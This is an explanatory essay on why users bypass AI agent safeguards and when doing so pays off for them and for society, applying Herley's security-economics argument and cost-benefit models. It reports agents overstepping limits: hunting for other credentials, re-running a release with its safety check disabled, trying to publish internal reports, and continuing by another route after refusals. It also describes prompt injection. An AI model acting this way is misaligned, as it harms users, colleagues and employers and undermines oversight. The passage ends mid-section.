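# When bypassing AI agent safeguards is rational for individual users

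## AI agent safeguards and the choice to switch them off

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in software on a person's behalf, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or paying for things. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so companies ship agents with safeguards, meaning features that stop, check or confine what the agent does. The most familiar safeguard is the permission prompt, a request that the user approve or deny an action before the agent takes it. Many users approve these prompts without reading them, or turn them off. Whether that is sensible depends on how much the safeguard burdens the user, what it prevents, and who would bear the damage if something went wrong.

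### From request to result

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The model only produces text. To act, it outputs a tool call, a structured request such as "open this file" or "run this command". The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then outputs its next tool call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, repeats this cycle until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

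Most safeguards are built into the agent's software and act between a tool call and its execution. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the software rather than the model enforces the permission rules. Anthropic explains that an instruction such as "be careful with my files" changes what the model tries to do but not what the software allows.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the simple example of a user who asks for a like button on a website. The agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result. Reading files inside the project normally needs no approval, but editing them may. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network require approval in Claude Code's Manual mode, so the edit and the test run can each bring up a prompt. Suppose the tests then fail because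 a software package is missing. Installing it requires a download from the internet, which also needs approval under Codex's default settings. The agent may then offer to upload the change to a code repository that the user shares with colleagues. The user can probably reverse everything before the upload if the project keeps a history of its files, but the upload also involves other people's work.

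A shopping task runs on the same loop, with fewer places to stop. Suppose the user wants a particular book and has connected the agent to Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent works out how the seller takes payment and files a spend request with the amount, the seller and a description of the purchase. The user approves or declines it on Link's website or app, and an unanswered request expires. After approval, Link issues a single-use card number, so the agent never handles the user's real card. If shipping or tax raises the total, the agent has to ask again. Stripe says that buyers who use Muse, Meta's personal agent, also approve the total of every purchase, in the chat itself.

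When an agent buys a book, the approved amount limits what it can spend even if the user wasn't paying attention, because a higher charge needs a new approval. The choice of book has no such protection, so a user who wants to catch a wrong edition has to read the agent's own description.

### What the safeguards cost the user

Permission prompts require attention, so a user who must keep answering them cannot start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as the drawback of the product's older default. Users must also judge each request. Prompts often show cryptic commands, and a user without the expertise to read them gets little protection from the interruption. Experts also suffer from approval fatigue, a decline in attention as they answer more prompts.

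An allow-rule is a standing setting that reduces interruptions by letting a class of actions run without a prompt. The user can write one by hand or create one by choosing "don't ask again". A narrow rule, such as one for a single project's test command, takes a few seconds to set up and weakens the safeguard very little. But it matches only that command, so the next unfamiliar command triggers another prompt, and the user must either keep adding rules or write a wider one.

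A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, so the user can do something else while the agent works inside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. OpenAI's Codex spares users much of this work by turning a sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default settings typically let the agent write only inside the current project and give it no network access. When a task needs more access, the agent has to ask the user for approval again. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the actions waiting for approval are often mundane.

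Under automated review, a second AI model allows or blocks each action in place of the user. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. It adds a short delay, incurs extra usage charges on some plans, and occasionally blocks a harmless action.

The user also gives up some control. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested several commercial agents as a user would and found that most tend toward one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can barely inspect or adjust. In one test, they set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the agent created an email draft without asking. They found no way to set permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, so some users have no opportunity to bypass safeguards.

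Spending limits cap what an agent can pay in one purchase or over a period. When Stripe launched the agent wallet, users had to review every payment, and Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* presented user-set limits as a later addition. Link now advertises a choice between approving each purchase and approving a budget for the agent to spend. A budget is in effect an allow-rule for money. It takes almost no effort to set up and becomes a nuisance only when a legitimate purchase exceeds it, but it doesn't prevent bad purchases that fit within it.

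### Forms of bypass

A bypass is a user's choice to switch a safeguard off, to allow actions in advance, or to approve them without reading them. Trębacz and colleagues treat all three as products of the same frustration, because an agent that stops more often gives its user more reason to avoid the stops.

Approving prompts without reading them is the hardest way to bypass a safeguard to observe, because careful and careless users press the same key. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The figure alone cannot show this, because most prompts probably concern routine commands that should be approved. Still, a user who does click by reflex is interrupted without being protected, and would at least save time by turning the prompts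 off.

Broad allow-rules are easy to underestimate. A programmer who is tired of approving small scripts can allow every command that begins with the word "python". Because Python is a general-purpose programming language, this rule permits nearly anything, including deleting files or sending data to a stranger. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had set exactly this rule. They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another Codex with no safeguards. These users worked at a company that builds such agents, so they were presumably better placed than most to know what the python rule meant.

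In bypass mode, the agent runs with few or no permission prompts. The option that enables it is called *dangerously-skip-permissions* in Claude Code. The Codex option, *yolo* for short, also removes the sandbox. The first time a user starts an interactive Claude Code session in this mode, and only then, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does unchecked. Claude Code still shows a few prompts, such as before certain commands that would erase the user's home directory, but Anthropic offers another setting that removes those too.

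The user's risk in bypass mode depends a good deal on where the agent runs. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments, such as a container (a sealed-off section of a computer) without internet access. A user who follows this advice gives up the prompts but keeps a sandbox, and the likely worst case is losing whatever the container held. If the isolation is incomplete, data can still leak. OpenAI warns that with its own full-access setting, a malicious project can send out anything available inside the container, including login credentials. Using bypass mode on a laptop full of personal files and work passwords is much riskier than using it in an isolated container.

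### What can go wrong

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour and sorts harmful actions by cause. The causes that matter most in ordinary use are these:

- **Overeager action.** The agent has understood the goal and goes further in pursuing it than the user would approve. One agent ran into a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another retried a software release with the safety check disabled after the check had failed.
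- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. A user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster of machines. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.
- **Hidden instructions.** Somebody plants text in a file, web page or other material that the agent reads, and the model follows it as though it came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A line buried in a document might tell a coding agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and a shopping agent could meet similar text on a seller's page.

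Overeager actions are a form of overreach, meaning action beyond the task the user gave. They are hard to catch because each one looks like reasonable problem-solving, and a user waiting for a result may welcome it. Prompt injection, by contrast, requires an attacker, and exposure grows as the agent reads more unfamiliar material. It is also hard to eliminate because, according to Michael and Roesner, agents unavoidably mix up instructions and data. Anthropic names another cause, a model that pursues its own goal. The company tests for this but had not seen it in practice when it described auto mode.

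The cause of an agent's harmful action affects which safeguard helps. A sandbox limits the damage whatever the cause, because it restricts what the agent can reach. A permission prompt helps against overreach if the user notices the extra step, but it helps against an honest mistake only if the user knows something the agent has missed, such as that the database is the live one.

### Whose loss, and what "rational" means

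Private loss is the part of a harm that falls on the user who made the choice. If a hobbyist leaves an agent running unattended and it overwrites an afternoon's work, only the hobbyist is worse off.

External loss, which economists call an externality, is the part of the loss that falls on people other than the user. If the agent in Anthropic's log had succeeded in deleting a stranger's computation, the stranger would have had to run it again, and the user who typed the vague request might never have found out.

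Damage that falls on a user's employer is also an external loss, though employees may overlook this because they tend to think of the company's systems as "ours". If an employee switches off the prompts and the agent wipes a company database, the employer pays for the recovery. Anthropic describes two near misses of this kind among its own staff, both of which auto mode blocked. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, the agent issued commands that would have shut down training jobs running on many machines. Harm at work is often partly private as well. These employees, for example, might also have suffered embarrassment or a reprimand.

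A bypass is rational, in the narrow sense used here, when the burden of keeping the safeguard exceeds the benefit the user can expect from it. The burden consists of time, interruption and set-up. The benefit is the private loss that the safeguard would prevent, weighted by its likelihood, plus any compensation the user would otherwise end up paying to other people. The liability share is the fraction of the external loss that the user ends up paying. Because this definition depends on expectations beforehand, a rational bypass can still turn out badly.

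A student building a toy game in a container, with a copy of the files elsewhere, can rationally bypass an AI agent's prompts. Answering them would take up much of the evening, the worst likely outcome of bypassing them is having to copy the files again, and nobody else is put at risk. If the folder held the only copy of the student's thesis, the prompts would probably be worth reading out of self-interest alone. At a summer job, the same agent might be connected to the employer's customer database. A student who expects a reprimand at most may still find it rational to switch the prompts off, but the employer and its customers could lose a great deal and had no say in the decision.

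## Herley's argument that ignoring security advice is rational

Security researchers were asking why people ignore safeguards long before AI agents existed. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley, then at Microsoft Research, argued that users reject security advice because following it would burden them more than the attacks do. His argument differed from the common explanations that users are lazy or that they need better training and easier tools.

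### A daily cost against a rare loss

Everyone who follows a piece of security advice spends effort on it, often every day, but the advice benefits only the people the attack would otherwise have hit. Even if the advice works perfectly, its benefit cannot exceed the total harm the attack now causes.

Herley writes *p* for the fraction of users who fall victim in a year, *H* for the harm to each victim, and Δ*p* for the amount by which the advice lowers *p*. The advice does more good than harm only if the extra effort it demands, ΔCost, satisfies

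ΔCost < Δ*p* × *H*

Researchers seldom know Δ*p*, so Herley also uses a cruder test that needs only the total damage from the attack. A piece of advice is a bad bargain for users as a group if

sum of ΔCost over all users > total direct losses

Direct losses here are the money that attackers take. The test favors the advice in one respect, because it assumes that the advice prevents all of these losses.

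In Herley's first example, which counts time instead of money, an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average loss is 6 minutes per user per year, or just under a second a day (Herley gives 0.98 seconds). Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more of people's time than the attack does, even if it stops the attack completely. If it stops only half of the cases, the limit falls to about half a second.

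Small daily demands add up across a large population. Herley calculated that taking one minute a day from each of the 180 million American adults he counted as online would cost $15.9 billion a year, valuing their time at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. A later paper, *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020), also found that effort is a large part of the burden. It sorts the burdens of advice about logging in into nine categories, five of which involve more human effort.

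Herley objects to the effort that security advice demands of users, but he does not say the advice is worthless. He accepts that strong passwords are better than weak ones, and in a note at the end he warns readers not to take the paper as encouragement to ignore security policies.

### Passwords, web addresses and certificate warnings

Herley lists seven common password rules. Three concern password strength, and the others tell users not to write the password down, share it or reuse it, and to change it often. Much of this advice does not protect against phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into typing their password, or against keyloggers, which record what they type. Both can steal a strong password as easily as a weak one, and Herley calls the benefit "moot" in such cases.

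The rule against reusing passwords has some benefit, because a thief who steals a password from one site may try it on another. But Herley and a colleague had estimated that the typical user had 25 accounts and about 6.5 passwords, so obeying the rule would mean remembering nearly four times as many. Herley thought this a poor trade, though he had no data on how often such thefts happened.

Herley's one estimate of actual password losses misstates the percentage it is based on. In the interview he draws on, in Computer Weekly's *PayPal security measures help stamp out fraud*, PayPal's security chief Michael Barrett put all fraud at 41 basis points, or 0.41%. Herley gives it as 0.49% of PayPal's revenue and calculates a loss of 13 cents per user, about one minute of work at the minimum wage. Revenue is also almost certainly the wrong base. eBay (2008), which owned PayPal, set aside $43.6 million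 for transaction losses in a single quarter. Glenbrook's *A Look at PayPal's Q3 2008 Financial Results* (2008) gives PayPal's loss rate for that quarter as 0.29%, which fits eBay's figure only as a share of the $14.8 billion in payments that PayPal handled.

PayPal reported $60 billion in payments for all of 2008. Fraud at 0.41% of that would be about $3.50 a year for each of the 70 million users Herley counts, or about half an hour of minimum-wage work. That still justifies only about five seconds of effort a day, and it includes every kind of fraud, so the correction weakens Herley's case without overturning it. Customers themselves bore even less of the loss, because PayPal compensates those whose passwords are compromised, as Barrett told Messmer in *PayPal CISO outlines antifraud strategy*.

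The second case is the advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing sites. This advice began with simple tips, such as distrusting addresses made of numbers. Attackers then registered names that differed from a bank's by one character, and later used addresses that began with the bank's name but did not belong to the bank. Users had to learn more rules each time, and legitimate sites broke those rules too. Bank of Ireland, for example, ran its online banking at an address that did not contain its name.

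Herley estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents per adult online, and caught 0.37% of users annually. If each victim spent 10 hours cleaning up, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. Reading web addresses for a minute a day to spot phishing would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Herley valued the clean-up time at $96 million. Even with the stolen money added, the harm was only about 1% of the cost of following the advice.

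However, this result depends on the assumption of a minute a day. Someone who logs in to a bank twice a week and checks the address bar for two seconds each time spends about three and a half minutes a year on it. On Herley's figures, that check would roughly break even if it prevented every loss.

His last case concerns digital certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. Browsers warn users when a certificate has expired or does not match the site. Herley found that nearly all such warnings were for legitimate sites with badly maintained certificates. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, and the few that did had valid ones. He knew of no evidence that a warning had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that close to 100% were false alarms.

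This count leaves out a possible benefit of the warnings. Herley himself explains that attackers avoid using certificates so that they don't trigger the warning. If so, the warnings deter some attacks, and attackers might change their methods if everyone clicked through. A user who ignores the warnings still gets this protection as long as enough other people heed them.

### What Herley means by "externalities"

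The "externalities" in Herley's title are mainly the indirect burdens that a criminal's actions place on others, rather than the losses that a careless user causes other people. These burdens include harm to a bank's reputation and the hours that victims spend clearing up, but the largest is the effort that everyone else puts into following security advice.

Users bear that effort themselves, so it counts in their own decision like any other private burden. The "no thanks" in the title means that users refuse extra work, not that they are content to let strangers suffer.

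Herley gives one example of harm to strangers, a spam campaign that sent 350 million messages and brought in $2,731 of sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds to deal with, the recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth more than ten times the spammer's sales. He uses the example to show how little criminals care about the losses they cause others, but a careless user can also disregard such losses.

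### The compliance budget

Herley's inequality applies to one piece of advice at a time, but people have to follow many pieces at once. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended on the costs and benefits to themselves and those they perceived for the company. The researchers proposed that each employee has a limited amount of effort to put into compliance, which managers should treat like any other budget.

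CyBOK's *Human Factors*, a chapter in a reference work on cybersecurity, explains that as security tasks add up over the day, people become more likely to bypass the next one. Typing a password takes seconds, but an employee who has forgotten it after a holiday may need 20 minutes just to reach the help desk. Some people install software that jiggles the mouse so that their screen never locks. According to Sasse, in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the effort users perceive matters more than the effort measured, so a two-second interruption may use up more of their willingness to comply than its length suggests.

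Herley adopts this idea. Once users have used up the budget, they can take on new advice only by dropping something else, so useless advice also displaces useful advice.

Seventeen interviews cannot establish how large anyone's budget is, but a larger study found the same conflict between security and getting work done. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, analysed 126 interviews at an energy company and 1,256 survey responses. In the interviews, half of the employees said they shared passwords to give colleagues quick access. One survey question described a looming deadline and colleagues who could not open the files they needed. About a third of respondents, the largest group, chose to email the restricted files to the whole group, even though they rated this as a serious breach.

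### Where the argument breaks down

The first difficulty is that ignoring security advice can harm others. Suppose the spam in Herley's example had gone out through 100 home computers whose owners had ignored advice to update their software. If an hour's work by each owner would have prevented the campaign, 100 hours of work would have saved strangers 1,944 hours. But the owners might have noticed nothing worse than a slow machine, so each had good reason not to bother. Herley's test for the whole population would also leave out this loss, because it counts only stolen money, not recipients' time.

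Bank fraud also separates the user's interest from everyone else's. Herley notes that banks absorbed nearly all the losses, and that US rules cap what customers can lose. A customer can rationally refuse even advice that would save the bank far more than the customer's effort is worth. So Herley is making two claims, that following the advice leaves the individual user worse off and that it leaves users as a whole worse off. His figures for reading web addresses support both claims, at least if the reading takes a minute a day, but when a bank covers the loss, the first can be true and the second false.

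Rare but very large losses are a problem too. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing 1,000 hours has the same average loss as Herley's 1% chance of losing 10, so his formula justifies spending the same one second a day on prevention. Most people would not treat the two alike, since they buy insurance against losses they could not absorb even though it costs more than the average payout. Rare losses are also hard to learn about. Among 10,000 users facing that risk, there is a 37% chance that nobody suffers the loss in a given year, which would make the precaution look useless.

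Herley is right that security experts often quote the worst case when users care about what usually happens. But estimating the average loss requires reliable data, and he admits that nobody knew how many accounts were compromised because of weak passwords. Some published figures were probably too high. In Dark Reading's *PayPal CSO* (2007), Barrett suspected that many estimates of phishing losses were about ten times too large. That would strengthen Herley's case on phishing, but not on threats that nobody had measured.

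Herley argues that users understand the risks better than the experts do, and that their refusal to follow security advice shows the burden is too great. This reasoning comes close to assuming its conclusion, and Herley ran no experiment to test it. Kirlappos and colleagues found that some employees misunderstood the risks, believing that files deleted from a USB drive could not be recovered or that a Windows password protected the data on a lost laptop.

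*By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a Bentham's Gaze blog post about research at University College London, gives a more modest account, in which busy people with limited knowledge use rules of thumb and settle for a choice that seems good enough. This habit may work well most of the time, but they may keep to it when the stakes have changed.

### How far the argument applies to AI agents

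Herley's premise about daily effort fits AI agents well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of file damage, found that some users turn off permission prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session. Even 100 prompts a day, at five seconds each, would take about 35 hours over 250 working days. By Herley's rule, the prompts would have to save the user at least 35 hours a year. They almost certainly wouldn't save that much for someone whose worst likely accident would lose them an afternoon of work. For someone who could lose 500 hours of work, the prompts would only need to lower the yearly chance of that loss by seven percentage points.

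Most prompts are probably false alarms as well, since Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten of them. Some of the remaining benefit may be moot in Herley's sense. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

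Herley's trust in users' judgement is harder to carry over to AI agents. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described growing less careful over time and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, as the compliance budget would predict. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness more than a considered view of the risk.

The size of the possible loss may also be very different. Herley's typical victim spends 10 hours recovering and gets the money back from the bank. An agent may have access to email, files and company systems at once, and some of what it does cannot be undone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore recommends sorting actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do, and saving prompts for those that no rule clearly allows or forbids. This also changes how much effort users must weigh against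 the possible loss, because a prompt that appears only before a dangerous action demands little the rest of the time, whereas Herley was writing about advice that burdens everyone every day.

There is also no obvious equivalent for agents of Herley's 0.37%. A rate cannot be calculated from the 290 damage reports because they omit the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Even an accurate average would be a poor guide for many users, since the risk depends heavily on where the agent runs.

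Harm to third parties is the largest gap in Herley's argument when it is applied to AI agents. The phishing losses that Herley counted fell mainly on banks, which knew about the problem and could pay for fraud detection. A colleague whose files an agent deletes may not know that anyone was running an agent, let alone that its approval prompts were off. Herley's test for the whole population still applies, but only if the losses include all the harm to other people, including lost time. Users will leave most of that harm out of their own calculations unless someone makes them pay for it.

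## Models of when a check is worth its cost, to the user and to everyone

Herley's inequality doesn't account for who suffers the harm. Splitting the harm into private and external loss gives two thresholds, one for the user and one for everyone together. A check here means a review of one agent action before it happens, either by the user or automatically.

### Two thresholds

The model needs six quantities:

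- *c* is the cost of one check, mostly the user's time.
- *p* is the chance that the action is harmful.
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer blocks.
- *L* is the private loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- *E* is the external loss.
- *s* is the liability share, between 0 and 1.

A check prevents a loss only if the action is harmful and the reviewer blocks it, which happens with probability *p* × *d*. Checking therefore pays the user if

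*c* < *p* × *d* × (*L* + *s* × *E*)

and pays society, meaning the user and everyone else together, if

*c* < *p* × *d* × (*L* + *E*)

The social condition leaves out the liability share because a payment from the user to a victim only moves the loss from one person to another.

When a check costs more than it is worth to the user but less than it is worth to everyone, bypassing it is rational for the user but harmful overall. If nobody else is at risk, or if the user pays for all the damage, the check is worth the same to the user as to everyone, so the user's choice is also the best one for society. A check with a very low cost is worth running by either measure. A slow check that catches little may not be worth running by either, even when a great deal of other people's property is at stake.

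### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent works in a project folder that gives it access to a database used by colleagues. The detection rates here come from studies covered in the section on experiments, and all the other values are invented. Reading a prompt takes 5 seconds, and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, so *c* is $0.083. One action in 10,000 is harmful. A harmful action costs the user $2,000 and other people $10,000, and the user expects to pay none of the $10,000.

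| Check | Cost per action | Worth to the user | Worth to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that stops 13.6% of harmful actions | $0.083 | $0.027 | $0.163 |
| Prompt that stops 5% | $0.083 | $0.010 | $0.060 |
| Automated review that stops 89% | $0.002 | $0.178 | $1.068 |

At a detection rate of 13.6%, the user is better off skipping a check that would benefit society as a whole. Reading a prompt benefits the user only if it takes less than about 1.6 seconds, but it benefits society if it takes up to 9.8 seconds. With 100 prompts a day over 250 working days, reading them all would cost about $2,080 of the user's time and prevent an expected $680 of the user's own losses. Skipping them leaves the user $1,400 a year better off and other people an expected $3,400 worse off.

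Liability could close this gap if the user expected to pay about 41% of the external loss. The user's decision depends on this expected share, *s*, rather than the share a court would assign in a given case. If the law made users pay in full but only one victim in five could trace the damage to its source, *s* would be 0.2, and the user would still skip the prompt.

At a detection rate of 5%, reading the prompt is not worthwhile even for society as a whole. Making this user liable for all the harm would not make reading worthwhile for them, and a rule that forced people to read such prompts would waste their time. Reading breaks even for society at a detection rate of about 7%, and for the user at about 42%, so between those rates bypassing the prompt is rational for the user but harmful to society.

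Automated review costs a fifth of a cent per action and is worth much more than that to the user, even if the user has no liability. Blocking harmless actions adds to the cost. If the reviewer wrongly stops one action in 200 and each takes a minute to sort out, that adds half a cent per action, more than the review itself costs, but the check is still worth it for the user. Once automated review is running, also asking the user to approve every action is hard to justify. Only 11% of harmful actions would get past the reviewer, so a prompt that stops 13.6% of those would be worth less than two cents to society but cost more than eight. This assumes that people are as likely to catch the harmful actions the reviewer misses as any others.

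The least certain number is *p*, because nobody has measured it for ordinary users. A value of one in 10,000 implies two or three harmful actions a year for someone who runs 100 actions a day, which is probably too high for a careful user. At one in 100,000, a prompt with a 13.6% detection rate would be worth 1.6 cents to society, and skipping it would be right on both tests. Automated review would still be worth its cost to the user.

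### When attention and effort vary

The thresholds assume a fixed detection rate, but approval fatigue lowers it as prompts add up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of prompts, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a floor of 20%. When fatigue began after 25 prompts, sending all 125 test actions for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though some of those ran without review.

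Turan assumed the shape of this decline rather than measuring it in people. Turan also labelled about two-thirds of the test actions as needing approval or blocking, a far higher share than in ordinary use, so the percentages don't indicate real error rates. But if attention declines at all like this, a needless prompt takes five seconds and also makes the user worse at judging later prompts.

With Turan's curve in the worked example, the user does best to read the first 54 prompts of a session and ignore the rest. Society would gain if the user kept reading, because even a 20% detection rate is above the social break-even point. A user who reads carefully in the morning and clicks through prompts in the afternoon may therefore be acting rationally.

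The value of those seconds also depends on what else the user could be paying attention to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economic theory of rational inattention to privacy notices. People put their attention where they expect the highest return, and they expect little from reading a notice because it is long, the harm is uncertain and distant, and reading it seldom changes the outcome. Clearer wording helps a little, but not enough to change whether people read the notice. A permission prompt is shorter and concerns something about to happen, so better wording may help more there by both raising *d* and lowering *c*.

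*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI system, and how much effort to spend checking the result. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. The worker and the employer have separate payoffs, and the employer sees only the outcome.

In their illustrative example, the worker's payoff can rise while the employer's falls. A worker who would spend 2.5 units of effort doing the task by hand gets a payoff of 2.0 from doing so, and the employer gets 6.75. If the worker delegates the task to AI without checking the output, the worker's payoff rises to 3.1 and the employer's falls to 4.9. A worker who is poor enough at spotting AI errors will choose this option. A worker who is much better at spotting them will delegate and check, which raises the payoffs to about 4.0 for the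 worker and 8.5 for the employer.

Huang and colleagues find that behaviour jumps at certain thresholds instead of shifting gradually. In the worked example, the user should read every prompt if they would catch more than 42% of harmful actions, and otherwise read none. Huang and colleagues also find that a better AI system can leave the employer worse off, because some workers then stop checking. Similarly, a user in the worked example with a detection rate of 13.6% reads prompts when one action in 3,200 is harmful but stops when the agent improves to one in 3,300, which raises the expected loss per action by about 12%.

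In the main model, the worker knows how reliable the AI system is and judges their own skill correctly. Harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it affects the employer. Real users are probably less well informed, so some will skip checks that would have benefited them. Others may read prompts out of concern for colleagues, which the thresholds also leave out, and so act as if *s* were higher than the law makes it.

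### When to interrupt a long task

The thresholds apply to one action at a time, but an agent may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) work out when an agent should stop and ask its user to confirm that the work so far is correct. Unlike a permission prompt, which comes before an action, this confirmation comes after the steps it covers.

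In an initial observational study, eight people used commercial agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip or filling a shopping cart. When the final result looked wrong, participants usually went back to the start, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked being asked to check only at the end.

The model turns this pattern into an expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and the agent will next ask after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

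*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm(*j*) + P(no error) × *T*\*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [diagnose(*i*+1 to *m*) + correct(*m*) + redo(*m* to *j*) + *T*\*(*m*−1)]

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i*+1 to *j*, and *T*\* is the lowest expected time from a given step onward. The user always spends time confirming step *j*. If there has been no error, the task simply continues. If there has, the user looks through the steps up to the first wrong one and corrects it, and the agent redoes the work from there. A program works backwards from the last step and picks the checkpoints with the lowest total.

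In the study's shopping task, each of the eight steps took the agent about 20 seconds. If step 2 goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With a check after step 4, it must redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. The extra check is worthwhile if the time it saves, multiplied by the chance of such an error, exceeds the time it takes to confirm.

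Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people in a simulated environment, with tasks in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks placed by the model and once with a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Time fell by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late, because the user had stopped for checks that found nothing.

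The experiment favoured frequent checking in two ways. The 13.54% time saving was measured only on pairs of trials that contained an error. The checks were also placed on the assumption that the agent gets each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time, and at those rates only about a third of tasks would finish without a mistake. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks under the model, and they would save less time.

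Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the measured time. The model counts a second of waiting the same as a second of reading, but someone who can do other work in the meantime loses much less by waiting. For that person, a check that interrupts that work may take up more working time than it saves.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers waiting from the side of an agent that needs information from a person who may be away. The agent can keep searching for the answer itself, and another search is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of success multiplied by what success would save, which is the price of the person's answer plus the expected wait for it. The rule concerns missing information rather than permission, but it shows why a prompt can delay work by far more than five seconds when nobody is at the keyboard. An agent may respond to that delay by looking for another way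 to answer a question, but it should not look for a way around a permission prompt.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only lost time. It assumes the agent can fix every error by redoing the step, so it leaves out errors that can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person or deleting a file for good. A schedule of checks based on time might let the agent send the email and ask for confirmation two steps later. They suggest also counting the money, emotional strain and risk involved in redoing a step, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

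The model also assumes that the user finds any error at the next check. In the formative study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, even though they knew they were there to evaluate the agent. The model's measure of cost includes only the user's own time. It can recommend a good schedule of checks for a private shopping list, but it would recommend the same schedule for a shared customer database if the steps took as long and failed as often.

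### Firms, liability and competition

Companies also decide how much checking to pay for, whether they run agents themselves or build them for others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a firm that chooses how many agents to run and how much to spend on verifying their work. In the model, the "priced liability wedge" is the extent to which unverified risk affects the firm's profits. It works much like the liability share, but it also includes insurance requirements and damage to the firm's reputation.

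For a given amount of agent work, the firm picks the verification budget *B* that minimises

cost of verification(*B*) + wedge × (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share(*B*)) × amount of agent work

Alignment is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the agents follow human intentions. The firm spends more on verification when the wedge is larger, when it runs more agents, or when the agents are less aligned. As the wedge approaches zero, verification spending falls to the lowest feasible level.

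Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm's agents would do $1 million of damage a year to outsiders without verification, and that each $100,000 spent on verification cuts the remaining damage by about 63%. A firm that bears all the damage would spend about $230,000, leaving $100,000 of damage. A firm that bears a fifth would spend about $69,000, leaving $500,000. A firm that bears a tenth or less would spend nothing, so a firm can stop verifying while it is still liable for part of the damage.

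Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's verification can help others by producing tools and shared knowledge. Each firm does all the work of its own verification but gets only part of the benefit, which gives it another reason to verify too little. Catalini and colleagues only sketch this argument and leave the full treatment for a later version. The model assumes that harm is proportional to the volume of unverified work, and it uses one number for the alignment of all agents. It cannot represent the choice facing a firm that runs some agents in a sandbox and others in a payment system.

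They also warn against using AI to verify AI, because two similar models may share blind spots. If so, the reviewer would miss many of the actions that the agent misjudged as harmless, and the 89% detection rate in the worked example could be an overestimate for the errors that matter. But they assume a large penalty for shared errors and don't measure it. If each check costs a fifth of a cent and we ignore wrongly blocked actions, the user in the example would gain from automated review until the detection rate fell to 1%.

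*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result about competition. It considers a company that provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer chatbot. Accidents cost those firms money through fines or lost reputation. The firms can reduce accidents by paying for extra safety training, and the provider can do the same for all the firms at once.

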